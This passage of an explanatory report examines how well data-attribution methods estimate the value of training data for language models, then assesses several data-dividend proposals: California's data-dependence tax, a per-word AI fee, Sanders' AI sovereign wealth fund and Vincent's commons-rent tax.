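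Other methods have reached much larger models, though mostly in later stages of training. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), the largest model in research on computing Data Shapley more efficiently has 7 billion parameters. Methods related to influence functions have run on larger models. The software that Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe in *dattri-LLM* (2026) ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four chips, but only in a speed test with 512 passages of text. They checked accuracy on smaller models. In a test on GPT-2, also with only 512 short passages, the estimates had a correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects of removing single passages and repeating the same training run. *LoRIF* reached about 0.40 in a similar test that used 1,024 examples and averaged over many training runs. Its experiment with a 70-billion-parameter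 model covered only fine-tuning, a later stage that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

Most of what the public wrote enters a language model during pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. The estimates are much weaker for this stage. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested their method, STRIDE, on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the largest trained on 18 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They compared its predictions with the results of retraining models on different subsets of the data. The average correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18, the best of the seven methods they compared. The calculation took only 9.9 hours on one chip for the largest model, so the amount of computation was not the main obstacle.

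Attribution methods also struggle when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When 50 documents stated a fact instead of one, the share of the right documents found by one leading method fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For another method, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The researchers reversed much of the drop by changing the loss formula and counting only the most relevant words in each document. But a real model's training data may include thousands of people praising the same restaurant, and a payment scheme has to find all of them.

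A scheme cannot avoid this by adding up individual estimates to get a coalition's value. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect of the group. In the opening example, A and B's leave-one-out values sum to 0, but the pair is worth 20. Matlin and colleagues also warn that data which helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. A scheme meant to encourage useful new data must take this into account, although a dividend for past work need not.

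These advances weaken the objection that valuation costs too much. A company could now estimate the value of data while it trains a model, perhaps for groups such as news sites or programming forums. The evidence does not yet support individual payments for pretraining data, because the estimates agree only weakly with the results of retraining. Vincent and Hecht also question whether it is worth calculating each person's share when millions of people contributed and every share would be tiny. Vincent wrote in June 2026 that attribution "will always be imperfect", and he still advises against individual payments.

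Even with better estimates, someone would still have to choose a payment rule. Wang and colleagues found negative values for about 16% of the texts in a widely used training dataset. The writers of those texts would receive nothing under clipping, but nearly all of them would receive something under shifting.

The choice of test set matters at least as much. When Wang and colleagues tested the model on a mathematical text, scientific papers earned far more than their share of the collection, and the value of general web pages soon turned negative before settling near zero. The Fresno reviewer might earn nothing on such a test but do well on one about where to eat in Fresno. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that testing on a particular task gives only a partial view of what the data did. Vincent and Hecht suggest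 using this dependence deliberately to create what they call a "restorative" dividend, though they did not simulate one. A test set that emphasized people whom AI currently serves badly would direct more of the money to contributors whose data helps those people.

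## Equal payments, public spending and who should be taxed

Vincent and Hecht argue that paying everyone the same amount still assigns values to people's data. If California taxed AI revenue and divided the money equally among its residents, it would in effect give each resident's data a value of 1 and everyone else's a value of 0. A state that did nothing would give all past contributions a value of 0. Contributors would then benefit only if the gains reached them some other way, for instance through better products.

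These numbers do not seem to measure the value of data. If the Fresno reviewer moved to Nevada, her value would drop from 1 to 0, although her reviews would still be in the model. A baby born in Fresno would have a value of 1 despite having written no reviews. In Forbes' *California Wants To Copy Alaska And Pay People A 'Data Dividend'*, the economist Ioana Marinescu explains that all Alaskans get the same oil payment because the oil belongs to them equally. The equal payment does not imply that each of them produced the same amount of oil. Someone could also believe that the reviews were worth a lot and still oppose a data dividend, perhaps because free search results had already compensated the reviewers.

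The argument is stronger for other decisions that a flat scheme still requires. If a scheme pays a fixed sum per review, it has to reject spam, and Vincent and Hecht point out that telling real reviews from spam is already a way of valuing data. Equal payment removes the need to compare one person's data with another's, but somebody still has to decide how much of a company's income comes from data so that the state can set a total. Vincent and Hecht suggest that an early scheme could do this very roughly, for example with a 1% tax on the revenue of firms chosen by a regulator.

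### The California plan

Vincent and Hecht had already helped design such a scheme with Yakov Feygin, Hanlin Li, Chirag Lala, Luisa Scarcella and Matthew Prewitt. The California Data Dividends Working Group circulated their plan as a working paper in August 2020. The final version, the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works*, followed in 2021.

Both versions start from the premise that data is valuable mainly in aggregate. The working paper compares a person's data to one seam on a shirt, because only the finished shirt has a market. The group concludes that a dividend should treat data as "our data" and go to the public collectively.

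The comparison supports only part of that conclusion. It explains why the Fresno reviewer could not sell her sixty reviews alone, and why the state might collect money on everyone's behalf. It doesn't show that the state should spend the money on schools rather than send it to people, since a clothing factory pays each worker a wage even though none of them could sell a seam on its own. That choice depends on which does more good.

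To raise the money, the group proposed a data-dependence tax, which would charge companies according to how much their revenue depends on personal data. The tax would roughly measure this dependence by the number of Californians whose data a company stores. A car dealership that uses customer records to schedule repairs would probably owe nothing, while a large social network would owe a lot.

The working paper explains several choices in the design:

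- The tax would fall on revenue, because many data-dependent companies keep their profits low while they expand.
- It would cover only the part of a company's revenue that comes from California, so moving the headquarters to Texas would not reduce the bill.
- The count of users would include people whom a company can recognize through a device, a cookie or an internet address, even if they never opened an account.
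- A separate flat tax on sales of personal data would stop companies from selling data to lower their user counts.

The group did not recommend rates, and its description of how they should vary is confusing. The main text calls for higher rates on companies with many users, but an appendix says the rate should fall with each new bracket of users so that companies still have a reason to grow.

Both can be true if the brackets add up to a single rate on all of the company's revenue. Suppose the first million users add nothing, each additional million up to 10 million adds 0.2 percentage points, and each million after that adds 0.1. A company with 5 million users would pay 0.8% of its revenue, and one with 30 million would pay 3.8%. But if each rate applied only to a slice of revenue, as in an income tax, falling rates would eventually favor the largest companies.

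The group also considered a simpler flat tax on every company that meets a test like the one in California's privacy act, which covers firms with more than $25 million in annual revenue, among others. It preferred the brackets because a flat tax could disadvantage small, young companies.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects that consumers would end up paying. This is plausible for a subscription service, which can raise its price. A free search engine would have to recover the money from advertisers or start charging its users.

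### Checks or public services

The working paper recommends spending the money on public services, such as debt-free higher education and public internet access, or on "baby bonds", savings accounts that the state opens for children at birth. It strongly discourages paying people according to the value of their data, because the methods for estimating that value are unreliable and the payments would create inequality and put pressure on poorer people to give up their privacy.

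Its main argument against equal checks is that they would be tiny. California expected to collect $13.1 billion in corporate tax in 2019, and the group assumed a very modest data tax would raise another $1.31 billion, a tenth as much. Divided among roughly 40 million residents, this is about $33 a year each, or $100 per household.

This is a weak argument against equal payment in general, since the tenth was a rough assumption. A tax that raised ten times as much would fund payments of $330 each. Low revenue is also a problem for the uses the group prefers. The working paper cites an estimate by the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity that closing the racial wealth gap would take $50,000 to $60,000 at birth for each child in the poorest quarter. About 420,000 babies were born in California in 2020. The $1.31 billion would provide about $3,100 for each of them, or $50,000 for about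 one in four of those in the poorest quarter.

Public spending does have an advantage regardless of the total amount available. The state could use $1.31 billion to build part of a broadband network, starting in the places with the worst connections, which no one could do with a $33 payment. The group also argues that public services help poorer households most, because these households spend a larger share of their income on things like transportation.

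The other argument against checks is that tax revenue falls in recessions, and legislators might then cut school funding to protect a popular payment. The group points to Alaska as a warning. A larger dividend would increase this risk because more people would rely on it. But schools that depended on a data tax would also lose money in a recession. A reserve built up in good years would help in either case.

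### A fee on every word

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (2023), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose equal payments from a much larger fund. Large technology companies would pay $0.001 for every word their AI generates, with similar fees for images. Raghavan and Schneier estimate that this would pay "a couple hundred dollars per person" a year.

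They don't show the calculation behind the estimate, but paying $200 to each of about 330 million Americans would cost $66 billion. At a tenth of a cent per word, companies would have to generate 66 trillion words a year, or about 550 words per American per day.

The more detailed version of the plan, *The AI Dividend* (2023), applies the fee to American organizations with more than $10 million in annual revenue. Every three months, the Commerce Department would divide the money equally among all adults (all residents, in the op-ed). Companies that paid the fee would get a license to train on public data, so the Fresno reviewer would receive her share but could not stop them from using her reviews.

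Raghavan and Schneier reject payment by contribution because nobody can reliably tell whose writing led to which output, and because paying people by the word would encourage them to post "endless drivel" or have an AI write it. An equal payment avoids both problems.

The fee is a crude measure of how much a company depends on public data. A product is exempt only if all its training data is private and the data's creators explicitly agreed to its use in AI. A company that had licensed 95% of its data would therefore pay as much per word as one that had licensed none.

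The fee could also become expensive. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI text is so much cheaper than human writing that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating it would be affordable for most uses. That is reasonable for a chatbot writing a letter, but an AI agent that wrote a million words of code and notes would owe $1,000, even if nobody read them. The idea has since returned to California politics. According to Gadget Review's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*, Tom Steyer, a hedge fund founder, proposed a "token tax" in March 2026 to finance a state fund for education, job training and cash payments.

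### Half of the stock

In a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, that would give the public part ownership of the companies. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would fund it through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock. The government would also get voting shares and seats on the companies' boards.

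Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders' office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), which is about $20,000 per American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person could receive about $800, compared with $33 under the California group's estimate.

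Sanders's justification is similar to the working group's. He told reporters that every tweet, email and article people write is "part of AI", so they should share in its financial gains. But the size of the stake doesn't depend on data. A company would give up half of its stock whether it had bought all its training data or copied it all from the web.

Many of the critics object to government ownership. Vincent lists the Washington Post's editorial board, the libertarian magazine Reason, the Cato Institute and David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, who warned of nationalization. On the left, the World Socialist Web Site (2026) argues that a government with half the shares would have a strong interest in propping up the companies' valuations. This is a serious problem for a dividend, because the $7 trillion exists only as long as share prices hold, and the government would be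 regulating companies whose share prices funded its program. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and a co-author praise the goals of democratic control and shared wealth but disagree with Sanders about how to reach them.

At the end of July, Schena (2026) wrote in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that such a fund would still "require many hard choices". Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026.

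### The commons-rent tax

The Sanders op-ed prompted Vincent to update the California plan in a post on June 7, 2026. The updated plan targets the money companies make from the "data commons", which includes Wikipedia, open-source code, public-domain books, and ordinary people's posts and clicks. Vincent wanted to avoid taxing AI, computing power or automation directly, since economists worry that such taxes could slow growth and investment.

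The California tax measured a company's dependence on data by counting its users. That works for Facebook, whose users supply much of its data, but the Fresno reviewer may never have used the chatbot that learned from her reviews. Vincent therefore proposes to start from what an AI system can do. His "presumptive commons-rent tax" assumes that a capable and profitable system owes a good part of its earnings to common data, unless the company shows otherwise. It would work roughly as follows:

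1. Auditors test the system's abilities. The more capable it is, the higher the default tax.
2. The company lists its data sources and labels each one, for example as licensed, public-domain or produced in-house. It also supplies proof of how it obtained them.
3. It documents how much it used each source, and at which stage of training.
4. It runs experiments, such as training a model with and without a source, to show how much that source contributed to the system's abilities.
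5. Auditors decide how much of the system's ability the fairly acquired data explains, and the tax falls accordingly.

In Vincent's example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year in economic rents, meaning income beyond what a business needs to keep operating. The government presumes that 50% of this comes from common data, so the taxable base is $5 billion. If the company shows that half of the data contribution came from licensed or similar sources, the base falls to $2.5 billion.

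Vincent does not say what rate would apply to the base. At 10%, the company would owe $250 million, or about 75 cents per American. Even if the government took the whole $2.5 billion, each person would get only about $7. The tax would have to cover many such companies to produce a noticeable check, so the case for pooling the money is strong. Vincent would put it into national funds, or ideally a global one, because people all over the world produced the data.

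The base is also uncertain, because a company with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs might have no rents. The California group chose to tax revenue for this kind of reason. The 50% is a placeholder. Vincent writes, "We just need to pick some number," and he chose this one partly because it appears in the Sanders plan.

Vincent acknowledges that computing power and better algorithms also make AI more capable. The presumed share roughly allows for this by leaving half of the rents untaxed. But if a company found a better algorithm and trained on the same data as before, its system would become more capable and its default tax would rise. Vincent describes reductions for licensed data and for contributing to the commons, but none for a better algorithm. He answers the related worry about taxing intelligence by saying that the tax falls only on capability that a company cannot explain.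 A company that used only licensed data, and could show that this data produced the system's abilities, would owe almost nothing.

This would be difficult to show because Vincent's tax requires a value for each source of data, though not for each person's data, and the methods for large language models are still weak. When sources overlap, a source's value depends on the test, so companies could choose the test that favors them. For example, a licensed news archive that covers the same events as millions of free web pages would seem nearly worthless if the test removed it from the full dataset, but very valuable if the test trained a model on the archive alone. Vincent suggests that a first version could sort the evidence into broad tiers instead of calculating exact scores, but auditors would still have to specify which experiments count.

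The auditors are another weak point. Vincent says that if companies captured them, "the whole thing fails". He would have tax authorities set the rules, a public technical board maintain the standards, and courts settle disputes. He also argues that auditors are likely to gain power over AI anyway, and that this would be one of the better uses of that power. Even if he is right, that does not make auditors harder to capture, and a tax worth billions would give companies more reason to try.

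Companies could also try to avoid the tax by training on text from another AI model. Vincent would apply the same obligations to that text as to the data used to train the model that wrote it. Companies could also buy licenses from their own subsidiaries, so he would check whether prices between related companies are fair. He concedes that a model's capability may eventually stop being a good sign of how much it depends on data.

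If the tax persuades companies to license their data, it will raise less money for the public. Vincent welcomes this, because the companies would be paying for data directly. But the payment might not reach the people who produced the data. If the company licensed the Fresno reviews from the website that published them, its tax would fall and the website would get the money. The reviewer would get nothing unless the website shared the payment, and she would also lose her share of what the tax would have funded.

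Vincent proposes a market in which the people who produce information bargain as a group. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers and artists need to negotiate as a group to get reasonable terms from AI developers. Otherwise, they expect that wealth will become more concentrated and that the supply of new information may collapse, since fewer people could make a living producing it. Estimates of data value would help the two sides negotiate a price, and Vincent imagines a mixture of upfront payments and royalties. The project's website, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy*, calls the approach "not a cure-all" and mentions SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which has negotiated over AI. Actors can refuse to work on the next film, but the Fresno reviewer's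 reviews are already in the model, so a group bargaining for her would face the same problem as Yang's project.
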